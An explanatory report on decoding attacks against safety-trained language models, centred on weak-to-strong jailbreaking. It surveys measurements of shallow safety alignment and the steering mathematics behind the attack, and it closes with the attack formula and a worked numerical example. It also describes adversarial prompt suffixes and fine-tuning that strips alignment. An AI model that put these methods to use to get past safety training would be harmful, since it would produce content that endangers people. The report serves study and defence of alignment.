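# Weak-to-strong jailbreaking and other decoding attacks on aligned language models

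## How a language model picks its next token, and how safety training changes the choice

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking gets a large, safety-trained language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The attacker runs two much smaller models beside the large one, one safe and one unsafe, and uses the difference between them to shift the large model's choice of words as it writes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues described the method in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2025) and tested it on models with up to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A jailbreak is any technique that defeats a model's safety training, and most well-known jailbreaks alter the prompt. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking belongs to a smaller family, decoding attacks, which interfere as the model's output is turned into text.

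### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

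$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution.

Hydari and Iqbal use a toy example of a customer-service assistant with only four possible next tokens. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a human, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, these become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

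A separate procedure, decoding, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats decoding as a kind of control distinct from training the model and writing the prompt. Most of what follows depends on that distinction, because whoever runs the decoding can change the text without changing the model or the prompt.

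The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the toy assistant would deny the request about once in fifty tries. Temperature changes how lopsided the draw is. A low temperature piles probability onto the leading token, and a high one spreads it out, as Hydari and Iqbal's figures show:

| Temperature | Look up order | Pass to a human | Ask a question | Deny request |
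|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2, the toy assistant could only look up the order (76%) or pass the case on (24%). Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.9, the toy assistant would keep three tokens, because the top two add up to only 84%. The set is small where the model strongly favours one continuation and large where many are plausible.

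These settings exist to make the text readable. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced top-p sampling, compared decoding methods by giving GPT-2 the same opening passage under each. Searching for the most probable continuation produced text that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the whole distribution produced gibberish, which the paper attributed to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often.

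Decoding settings chosen for readability also affect refusals. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to a refusing first word and 2% to an agreeing one. Greedy decoding will never produce the agreeing word, and neither will top-p sampling at 0.9. Plain sampling will produce it about once in fifty attempts, and a higher temperature will produce it more often.

One early token can greatly change a response, because the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token continuations. Safety training can directly cover only a tiny fraction of them, and the model's behaviour on the rest depends on how far the training generalises.

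The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given the question and everything already written. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid q) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and the log-probability falls without limit as the token becomes less likely. In the toy case at temperature 1, it is −0.45 for looking up the order and −3.96 for denying the request. Adding two log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, and subtracting them divides the probabilities. The arithmetic of weak-to-strong jailbreaking is one such subtraction and one such addition at every token.

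### Base, aligned and unsafe models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers then train it further, usually in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference-based training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known form, it learns to produce the sort of answers that people rated highly. The result is an aligned model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses "aligned" narrowly, to mean trained not to generate harmful content, and this report does the same.

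Alignment training adjusts the model's weights, which determine the next-token distributions, rather than adding rules or a separate filter. A refusal is a string of tokens that this adjustment has made very likely. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's aligned model with seven billion parameters, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's aligned Gemma model of the same size began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

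Qi and colleagues tested the same instructions on models with and without the extra training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and its aligned version to none. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 2.1%.

An unsafe model is one that answers harmful requests, either because it was never aligned or because further training removed its alignment. Zhao and colleagues tried both kinds as guides for the large model. They made their main unsafe model by training the aligned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 further until it answered over 95% of malicious questions. A base model is a less thorough substitute because, going by the Llama figure above, it gives no harmful answer to nearly a third of harmful instructions, even without safety training.

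### Measuring the gap between two models

To say where a safe and an unsafe model differ, researchers need a number for how far apart two next-token distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P is the safe model's distribution and Q the unsafe model's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $y$ in the vocabulary. For each token, one asks how many times likelier P makes it than Q does, takes the logarithm, and averages the results with P's own probabilities as the weights. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, lists the main properties: the divergence is never negative, it is zero when the distributions match exactly, and it can be infinite.

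A low divergence means that an observer would need to see many tokens drawn from P to tell that they didn't come from Q, while a high one means that a few would be enough. If two models choose only between a refusing and an agreeing first token, and the safe one splits its probability 95 to 5 while the unsafe one splits it 5 to 95, the divergence is about 2.65 (using natural logarithms). If one splits 60 to 40 and the other 50 to 50 at a later position, the divergence there is about 0.02.

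The order of the two models matters because the divergence of P from Q generally differs from that of Q from P. A token adds a lot to the total if it is likely under P and very unlikely under Q, but little if the probabilities are reversed. The divergence is infinite when Q gives zero probability to a token that P can produce. Top-k and top-p sampling create such zeros, so the comparison has to use the distributions before truncation.

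A high divergence shows that two models differ at some position, but the difference may have nothing to do with safety. For example, the models might open with different pleasantries and then both refuse. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by comparing the models on ordinary questions as well as malicious ones.

### What the attacker has to control

To carry out a decoding attack, an attacker must be able to read the model's token probabilities and overrule its choice of token. Anyone who holds the model's weights can do both. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the weights and run the whole loop of scoring, picking and appending tokens on their own machine, without the filters that a company might add to its hosted service. Zhao and colleagues assume this setting.

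Without the weights, an attacker's options depend on what the hosted service exposes, which varies among commercial products. If a service returned the full probabilities for each token and let the user supply the beginning of the answer, an attacker could do the same arithmetic remotely, one token per request. If it returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, the attacker could adjust only those. Zhao and colleagues expect their attack to work on closed models that reveal part of the scores, but they tested only open ones and call the closed case "theoretically feasible but unverified". A user who receives only text can do little more than change whatever sampling settings the service offers and ask again.

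Attacks on the prompt require much less access to the target model. Zou and colleagues appended a string of characters to a harmful request. They used a program to search for a string that would make the answer begin by agreeing, and ran the search on small open models whose weights they had. The strings carried over to models they could reach only through a public interface, with success rates of up to 84% on the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on that year's Claude. The attacker needs the weights of some model to run the search, but not those of the target.

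Retraining attacks change the target model's weights, so that from then on it answers harmful requests under ordinary decoding. Retraining a model with 70 billion parameters takes a lot of computing hardware, so Zhao and colleagues retrained a small model and used it to steer the large one.

*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* compares how much computation different attacks need by counting passes through the model. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which training relies on, computes how to change the weights or the input to get a different output. By the paper's count, searching for a prompt takes on the order of a thousand forward passes and a hundred backward passes, and retraining takes about a hundred backward passes. The paper lists a single forward pass for its own attack, evidently counting a whole answer as one pass, since every token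 needs its own computation.

The same comparison lists four things an attacker might modify: the user's input, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation), the weights and the sampling settings. Zhao and colleagues mark weak-to-strong jailbreaking as modifying none of them. This is accurate, but it makes the attack look less demanding than it is, because the list omits control over the next-token probabilities, which the attack requires.

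### The test questions and the two claims

Three sets of harmful requests recur in the experiments. AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues, has 520 instructions in the version Zhao and colleagues used, covering threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. MaliciousInstruct has 100 questions based on ten malicious intentions, including sabotage, theft, defamation, tax fraud and hacking. Qi and colleagues used 330 instructions from HEx-PHI, which span 11 categories of harmful use.

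Zhao and colleagues count an attack as a success when the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Separately, they have a scoring model, GPT-4 and human raters judge how harmful the answers are. Qi and colleagues ask GPT-4 whether each answer is harmful. The two papers' success rates are therefore not directly comparable, and the reliability of each rate depends on the test used.

Zhao and colleagues make two claims that need testing. The first is that safe and unsafe models differ mostly at the start of an answer, so a safe model that gets past its opening refusal will continue much as an unsafe one would. Qi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing aligned models with their base versions, and call this shallow safety alignment. The second claim is that a small unsafe model can exploit this in a much larger aligned one by changing its first few token choices, after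 which the large model writes the harmful answer with its own greater ability. The attack might fail against a model with shallow alignment if the small model's influence is too weak, and it might succeed even against a model with deep alignment if the small model keeps steering every token.

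## Measurements of where safe and unsafe models differ

To test the claim that safe and unsafe models differ mostly at the start of an answer, researchers give both models the same question and partial answer, then measure the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. They repeat this, adding one token at a time, until the answer ends. They then average the divergence at each position over many questions. If the claim is right, the average should start high and fall at later positions.

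The method compares the two models' next tokens after the same text, but the models would write different texts. Once the safe model has written "I cannot" and the unsafe one "Sure", comparing their next tokens means little. Researchers therefore choose one text and feed it to both models, and their choice affects what the curve means.

### Llama 2 and an unsafe version of it

Zhao and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 2, the aligned 7B and 13B chat models and their unsafe 7B model. The prompts were malicious questions from AdvBench and general questions from a public instruction dataset. The unsafe model wrote each answer, up to 256 tokens long, and all three models computed a distribution for the next token at every position. The curves show averages over 500 samples.

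On both malicious and general questions, the divergence between the safe and unsafe models is highest at the first tokens and falls logarithmically as the answer gets longer, steeply at first and then more slowly. The divergence is also lower when the prompt contains an adversarial addition. Zhao and colleagues take the curves as evidence that a safe model is likely to continue a harmful answer once it gets past its opening refusal.

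It makes sense to compare the models along the unsafe model's own answers, because the attack pushes a large safe model onto a similar path. But the gap between the models also shrinks as they answer general questions, which is a reason for caution. Neither model has anything to refuse there, so refusal can't explain the decline. A likely reason is that an answer can begin in many acceptable ways, and the words already written then narrow what any model can write next. The part of the gap that concerns safety is the amount by which it is larger on malicious questions than on general ones.

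Zhao and colleagues also compared the ten most probable tokens of each model at each position. The two lists share about 50% of their tokens at the start of an answer and over 60% as it gets longer. The researchers take this as a sign that a safe model can easily drift into a harmful answer, since the tokens an unsafe model would choose are often already among the safe model's candidates.

Overlap is a crude measure because it ignores probabilities. Two models could share all ten tokens while one gives a refusing word 95% and the other gives it 0.1%. An attacker would want to know whether the unsafe model's most likely token is usually on the safe model's list, and an overlap of 50% doesn't show that. Overlap rises by only one token in ten over a whole answer, which is small next to the steep early fall in divergence. Since the lists of candidates change so little, most of the early divergence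 must come from how the models rank and weight those candidates.

### Aligned models and their base versions

Qi and colleagues compared two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the aligned 7B Gemma, with their base models. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to all 330 HEx-PHI instructions, then ran all the models on these answers. For both families, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

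The result agrees with that of Zhao and colleagues, although the comparison differs in two ways. First, it uses a base model, which has had no chat training, whereas the unsafe model of Zhao and colleagues started as a chat model. The divergence from an aligned model therefore includes everything that chat training changes, such as tone, layout and whether the model answers at all. Second, the text came from an outside model rather than from one of the pair. The curve falls in both cases, so one odd choice of model or text is unlikely to have produced the shape.

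Qi and colleagues also retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, and a few training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. They compared the retrained model's token distributions with those of the original aligned model, this time on text the retrained model wrote. The retraining had changed the distributions far more at early positions than at later ones. So the distributions change most at the early tokens both when safety training is added and when harmful training removes it.

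*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares a newer aligned model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its base model. On HEx-PHI questions, the paper reports a divergence of about 1.8 at the early positions, falling to about 0.5 later.

### Starting a base model with a refusal

The curves cover only harmful answers, so they can't show what happens when an unsafe model starts with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting the base model's answer with one of the aligned models' stock refusal phrases, or a longer variant, and letting the model continue. GPT-4 judged whether each result was harmful, and the table gives the share that were.

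| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

With the best opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to about 2% of instructions. The Gemma base model did so for 1.0%, slightly less than the 2.1% for the aligned Gemma model without a supplied opening. The length of the opening matters because a bare apology can still lead into an answer, and with one, about 14% of answers were harmful in both families. Adding "but I cannot" rules out most of the ways the sentence could turn into compliance.

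Qi and colleagues explain that a refusal followed by no help is a common pattern in ordinary language, which a base model has already learned from its training text. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe merely by making a few opening words more likely. The test shows that this shortcut exists, and the curves suggest that training takes it, though Qi and colleagues themselves say only that current models are "likely" exploiting it. (Why training would favour the shortcut is a separate question.)

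The judge checked only for harm, so a base model that apologised and then went off topic would count as safe. An aligned model usually explains its refusal and may offer an alternative. The results therefore show that base models rarely produce harmful responses when those responses begin with a refusal, but not that they behave like aligned models.

### What a falling curve can and cannot show

Qi and colleagues describe their result in terms of a budget, most of which safety training spends on the first few tokens. There is an exact sense in which the divergences at single tokens add up to a total. If P and Q are the two models' distributions, then

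$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\mid q)\,\|\,Q(y\mid q)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the divergence between the models' distributions over whole answers. The right side averages the divergence at each position over partial answers sampled from P, then sums over positions. The equation holds because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

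The condition is that P, the model named first, writes the text. The main experiments don't meet it, because Zhao and colleagues put the safe model first and let the unsafe one write, and Qi and colleagues used text from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their curves show how far apart the models are along a harmful answer that the aligned model would almost never write by itself. They don't show how the total change from safety training is distributed over the answer. Of the curves above, the one for the retrained Llama model does meet the condition, since that model wrote the text and is named first.

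Even where divergences can be added across positions, later tokens can contribute more in total than the early ones. With the figures for Llama 3.1, if the first ten tokens each have a divergence of 1.8 and the next 190 each have 0.5, the first ten contribute 18 and the rest contribute 95. The early tokens then have the highest divergence per token but only about a sixth of the total. Whether most of the total comes from the opening depends on how low the divergence falls and how long the answers are.

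A divergence of 0.5 is also well above zero. In a choice between two tokens, it corresponds to one model splitting its probability roughly 74 to 26 and the other 26 to 74, while a divergence of about 1.8 corresponds to 90 to 10 against 10 to 90. If the later tokens differed by 0.5 only in matters of safety, the later part of the answer would look well defended. Refusals have little success at later positions, possibly because much of the remaining divergence has nothing to do with refusing.

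The measure is also a poor indicator of how likely the safe model is to produce the harmful token, which is the probability an attacker cares about most. Suppose an unsafe model gives 5% to a refusing first word and 95% to an agreeing one. A safe model that gives them 97% and 3% has a divergence of 2.77 from it, while one that gives them 99.9% and 0.1% has a divergence of 2.98. The two values would look similar on the curve, though the second safe model agrees thirty times less often. The rare agreeing word hardly affects the divergence because each word is weighted by the safe model's own probability.

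Differences in model size also make these comparisons harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that the safe 13B model diverges more from the unsafe 7B model than the safe 7B model does, and took this to mean that the stronger model has "better resistance" to harmful input. But the larger gap could come from size, safety or both. One 7B model is a retrained copy of the other, while the 13B model has different weights throughout and would diverge from a 7B model on harmless questions too.

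A fair test would compare the two safe models with each other to measure how much divergence comes from size when both refuse. The paper's appendix describes computing the divergence for every pair of the three models, but the argument about resistance doesn't use this comparison. An unsafe 13B model would also help. The attack succeeded about as often on the larger Llama models as on the smaller ones, which doesn't support the idea that the larger models' greater divergence protected them.

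### How much of the difference concerns safety

Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model makes more probable than the aligned model does. On HEx-PHI questions where the answer already had an opening designed to bypass refusal, they found about 45 such tokens at the first three positions and about 35 from the fifteenth onwards. On ordinary instructions, they found about 30 and 25 at the same positions. These counts must cover only a short list of top-ranked tokens, since a whole vocabulary would normally contain many thousands of base-favoured tokens.

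The most frequent base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, few of them harmful in themselves. Bach and colleagues interpret them as places where safety training was incomplete. A simpler explanation is that chat training changes how a model formats and punctuates text, and a comparison with a base model picks up those changes along with any that concern safety. The results on ordinary instructions support this explanation, because the count falls on them too and is only 15 tokens higher on harmful questions at the start and 10 higher later.

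The evidence is somewhat weaker because the token analysis compared a Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned model from the previous release, Llama 3. Some of the listed tokens may reflect differences between the two releases, and the experiment cannot separate them out.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, tried to separate the divergence that matters for safety from the divergence that doesn't. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before answering, and compared each model with a copy of itself prompted to refuse harmful requests. The method comes from a form of training in which the prompted copy teaches the unprompted one. The unprompted model wrote the text, and at each position the researchers recorded the most probable next token with and without the prompt.

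About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence. Liu and colleagues sorted the token pairs in that group into six classes. They regarded three as relevant to safety: a turn towards refusal (such as "The" becoming "But"), a shift from doing the task to examining it ("make" becoming "check"), and explicit words about risk or refusal. The other three were function words and punctuation, word substitutions that left the decision unchanged, and positions where both conditions favoured the same token with different confidence.

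At the positions where the models differed most, the safety-related classes made up 29.0% of the tokens and 48.3% of the divergence. The researchers judged the changes behind the rest of that divergence irrelevant to safety. Across everything the models wrote, these safety-related tokens made up about 2% of tokens and 39% of the divergence, so a curve of total divergence mostly reflects other tokens.

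The same paper also reports that, during training, safety-related tokens accounted for an average of only 7.3% of the divergence across the whole text. Training was reducing the divergence at those tokens, which probably explains at least part of the difference between the two figures. The 48.3% figure describes the model before this training, so it is the better guide to how the safe and unsafe conditions initially differ.

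The sorting looks reliable. Three people classified 600 of the token pairs without seeing the automatic labels, and the automatic method agreed with their majority on 95.1% of the decisions between safety-related and neutral. It is less certain that the neutral tokens really are neutral. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on one class at a time. Before training, it defended against 54.4% of harmful requests, averaged over four test sets. This rose to 79.3% after training only on positions where the favoured token stayed the same, and to 78.0% after training only on turns towards refusal.

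Answers averaged about 115 neutral tokens but only one turn towards refusal in every three answers, so the turns towards refusal were much more effective per token. Still, the tokens labelled neutral carried enough information about safety to raise the defence rate by 25 points. Small changes in confidence across a hundred positions can apparently matter even when no single position looks like a decision.

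In a separate test with the same model, Liu and colleagues trained on 2% of tokens, chosen in three ways. The defence rate was 80.4% with randomly chosen tokens, 85.3% with the highest-divergence tokens, and 90.0% with tokens chosen by the safety-related classes. Raw divergence therefore identified the relevant tokens better than chance, but less well than the safety-related classes did.

### Whether newer models show the same pattern

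Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself given a safety prompt, the same kind of comparison Liu and colleagues made. Using 500 harmful examples, they measured the KL divergence between the two, combining both directions, at each token position in text the model wrote without the safety prompt. The divergence peaks within the first 10 tokens and fades after about the 30th.

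Comparing the model with and without the prompt is a reasonable substitute for comparing a safe model with an unsafe one, because the unprompted model is not very safe. It gave harmful answers to 83.2% of the requests in one standard test set and 61.9% in another. The prompted copy is a less certain substitute for an aligned model. Across three models and three safety prompts, Fu and colleagues found that adding a prompt changed the answer from unsafe to safe for 9% to 78% of harmful requests. The height of a curve like theirs must depend on how well the prompt works.

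Fu and colleagues also separated the effect of a token's position from that of the token itself. For the ten tokens with the highest divergence, most of the divergence was beyond what position alone would predict. The divergence was large at words that begin an agreeing answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and also at "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text. Early tokens stand out partly because these words occur there.

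The asterisks and "Title" suggest that formatting can be more than style. A model that opens with a heading has begun to write the document the user asked for, so a formatting mark can be the first sign of compliance. Classifying all punctuation as neutral would miss such cases. Some of the formatting tokens that Bach and colleagues found may also be signs of compliance, though they appeared on ordinary instructions too.

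In reasoning models, it is also unclear where an answer starts. Liu and colleagues show one example in detail, where a user presents a harmful request as a thought experiment. The model begins by deliberating, and the classifier labels eight of its first 128 tokens as related to safety. The paper displays four of these, at positions 45, 59, 82 and 118. The last has by far the highest divergence, 11.25, where the unprompted model favours "user" and the prompted copy favours "safety". This is a single example, chosen to illustrate a method, but it has a safety-related peak well past the point where the average curve for Qwen3-0.6B has died away. An average over hundreds of answers could easily hide such peaks, since they would fall at a different position in each answer.

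Another experiment in the same paper measures behaviour instead of probabilities. The unprompted model wrote the beginning of an answer, the prompted copy finished it, and a safety classifier judged the whole. As the beginning got longer, the share of answers that the prompted copy could make safe dropped sharply. The instruction to refuse had less effect the more of a harmful answer the text already contained, which fits what Zhao and colleagues inferred about safety training from their curves.

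The early peak appears in Llama 2, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with several choices of text and comparison model. Training can change the shape of the curve. Qi and colleagues raised the later divergence by training a model to return to refusing after a harmful beginning. All of these curves come from open-weight models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't compute them for the large commercial models, because this requires complete next-token distributions from both an aligned model and a version of it without the safety training.

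## The mathematics of steering a large model with two small ones

The early gap between safe and unsafe models helps an attacker only if the difference between two small models can change what a large one writes. Researchers had already worked out the mathematics for this to make generated text less repetitive, less toxic and more helpful. Zhao and colleagues used nearly the same equation to make a large model produce harmful text.

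### Subtracting one model from another

The simplest version needs only two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that repetition and drifting off the topic are commoner in small models than in large ones. They scored each possible next token by the difference

$$\log P_{\text{large}}(y_t) - \log P_{\text{small}}(y_t)$$

and favoured tokens with a high score. In one of their examples the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the correct next token is the year 1961. The large model gives the year a probability of only 0.1 and leans towards repeating the place names. Subtracting the small model's log-probabilities moves the year ahead of them.

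Used alone, the difference can favour nonsense. In the same example, the large model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small one gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both are negligible, but the first is about 37,500 times the second, so "NetMessage" gets the highest score of any token. The difference can also give the right token a low score. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the difference is close to zero. Li and colleagues solved both problems by considering only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the top token's.

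### An expert and an anti-expert

A year earlier, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, had combined three models: a base model that writes the text, an "expert" trained on desirable text, and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are their raw scores for the next token, the new distribution is

$$\tilde P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big) \;\propto\; P\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

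The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to one. The two forms agree because a log-probability is a raw score minus a constant that is the same for every token, and the rescaling removes that constant. α sets how far the two small models can shift the base model's probabilities.

The base model's own probability stays in the product, which gives some protection against nonsense. With α = 1, a token like "NetMessage", which has a base probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, would need a ratio above 37,500 to matter, since a ratio of 37,500 gives a product of only about 0.0001.

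Liu, Sap and colleagues first used the rule to make GPT-2 less toxic, training the expert and anti-expert on public comments that people had labelled. When they drew 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts, GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, and GPT-2 with the helpers did so for 13%. Helpers built from the smallest GPT-2 did about as well (12%) as helpers the size of the base model. Training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match the best earlier method.

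Their second application was sentiment. They trained one helper on positive film reviews and one on negative reviews. On neutral prompts, where GPT-2's continuations were positive half the time, steering with α = 3.2 made 94% of continuations positive, and steering with α = −3.2 made 4% positive. Changing the sign of α does the same as swapping the expert and the anti-expert, so a method for making a model less toxic can also make it more toxic.

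### Why the difference behaves like training

*DExperts* offered the rule as a practical recipe. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, supplied a reason why it should work. They treat fine-tuning as a search for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. If $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r(q,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to question $q$, the search is for the distribution π that maximises

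$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(q,y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

(A constant that sets the weight of the second term can be folded into the reward.) The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)\,e^{\,r(q,y)}$$

where $Z(q)$ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this $\pi^*$ into the quantity to be maximised. It becomes $\log Z(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on π, so the best choice is the one that brings the divergence to zero, π* itself.

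The useful step is to run the equation backwards. Take any fine-tuned model $P_{\text{ft}}$ and define the reward as

$$r(q,y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{ft}}(y\mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}$$

With this reward, the solution is exactly the fine-tuned model. One therefore doesn't need to know what reward the developers used, or whether they used one at all. Mitchell and colleagues call the log-ratio a "behavior delta", and it scores any answer to any question. So one can compute it with two small models and apply it to a large one:

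$$\tilde P \;\propto\; P_{\text{large, ref}} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{small, ft}}}{P_{\text{small, ref}}}$$

This is the *DExperts* rule with α = 1, and it approximates the large model as if it had received the small model's fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues call it emulated fine-tuning. Averaged over the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, steering a large base model this way closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models.

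Alisa Liu, the first author of *DExperts*, then led a larger test of the same equation. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, steered the 70B base version of Llama 2 with the 7B chat and base versions, and compared the result with Meta's own 70B chat model:

| Test | 70B base | 70B base steered by 7B pair | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
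| Arithmetic word problems (correct) | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, free answers (true and informative) | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (correct) | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |

On average, the small pair closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models, but the results varied widely. Toxicity disappeared, while on arithmetic the steering closed only about half of the gap. Style seems to transfer from small models to large ones more easily than skill does, and refusal is largely a matter of style.

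The changes to single tokens support the same conclusion. Liu, Han and colleagues listed the words whose probability the steering raised most on the misleading questions. They include "Here", "While", "There" and "provide", the last most often in the phrase "I cannot provide". Among other things, the small pair was making the large model more likely to decline. An attacker wants to reverse the sign of this effect so that the large model declines less often.

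### The weak-to-strong formula

Zhao and colleagues start from a large model that is already aligned. Their expert is the small unsafe model and their anti-expert is the small safe one. At each position of the answer, the attacker's decoding loop computes

$$\tilde P(y_t\mid q,y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;P_{\text{target}}(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})\left(\frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})}{P_{\text{safe}}(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

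The first factor is the target model's own probability for the token. The fraction is how many times likelier the unsafe guide makes the token than the safe guide does. It is above 1 for tokens that removing the safety training made likelier, below 1 for tokens it made less likely, and close to 1 for everything else. The amplification factor α raises the fraction to a power, and $Z$ is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, which brings the total back to one. In log-probabilities the rule is an addition:

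$$\log\tilde P = \log P_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\big(\log P_{\text{unsafe}} - \log P_{\text{safe}}\big) - \log Z$$

In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, the attack emulates harmful fine-tuning of the large model. The small model is fine-tuned instead, and the log-ratio applies the effect of that training to the large model.

The method needs the safe guide because a small model's probabilities reflect much that has nothing to do with safety, including its errors. Multiplying the target's probabilities by the unsafe guide's alone would carry those errors into the output too. If both 7B guides favour the same wrong fact, dividing the unsafe guide's probabilities by the safe guide's cancels that preference and leaves the 70B model's own in place. The division works best when the guides differ only in the trait in question. Liu, Sap and colleagues found this when they replaced their expert with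 the base model. The text became less fluent, which they attributed to a weaker contrast.

Each 7B guide has a tenth of the parameters of a 70B target, so running both adds only about 20% to the computation for each token.

### A worked example

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens: one that begins a refusal, one that begins a compliant answer, and one that stands for everything else. The model is about to choose the first token of its answer to a harmful question, and α is 1.

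| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Safe guide | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe guide | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe ÷ safe | 0.056 | 18 | 1 |
| Target × ratio | 0.053 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

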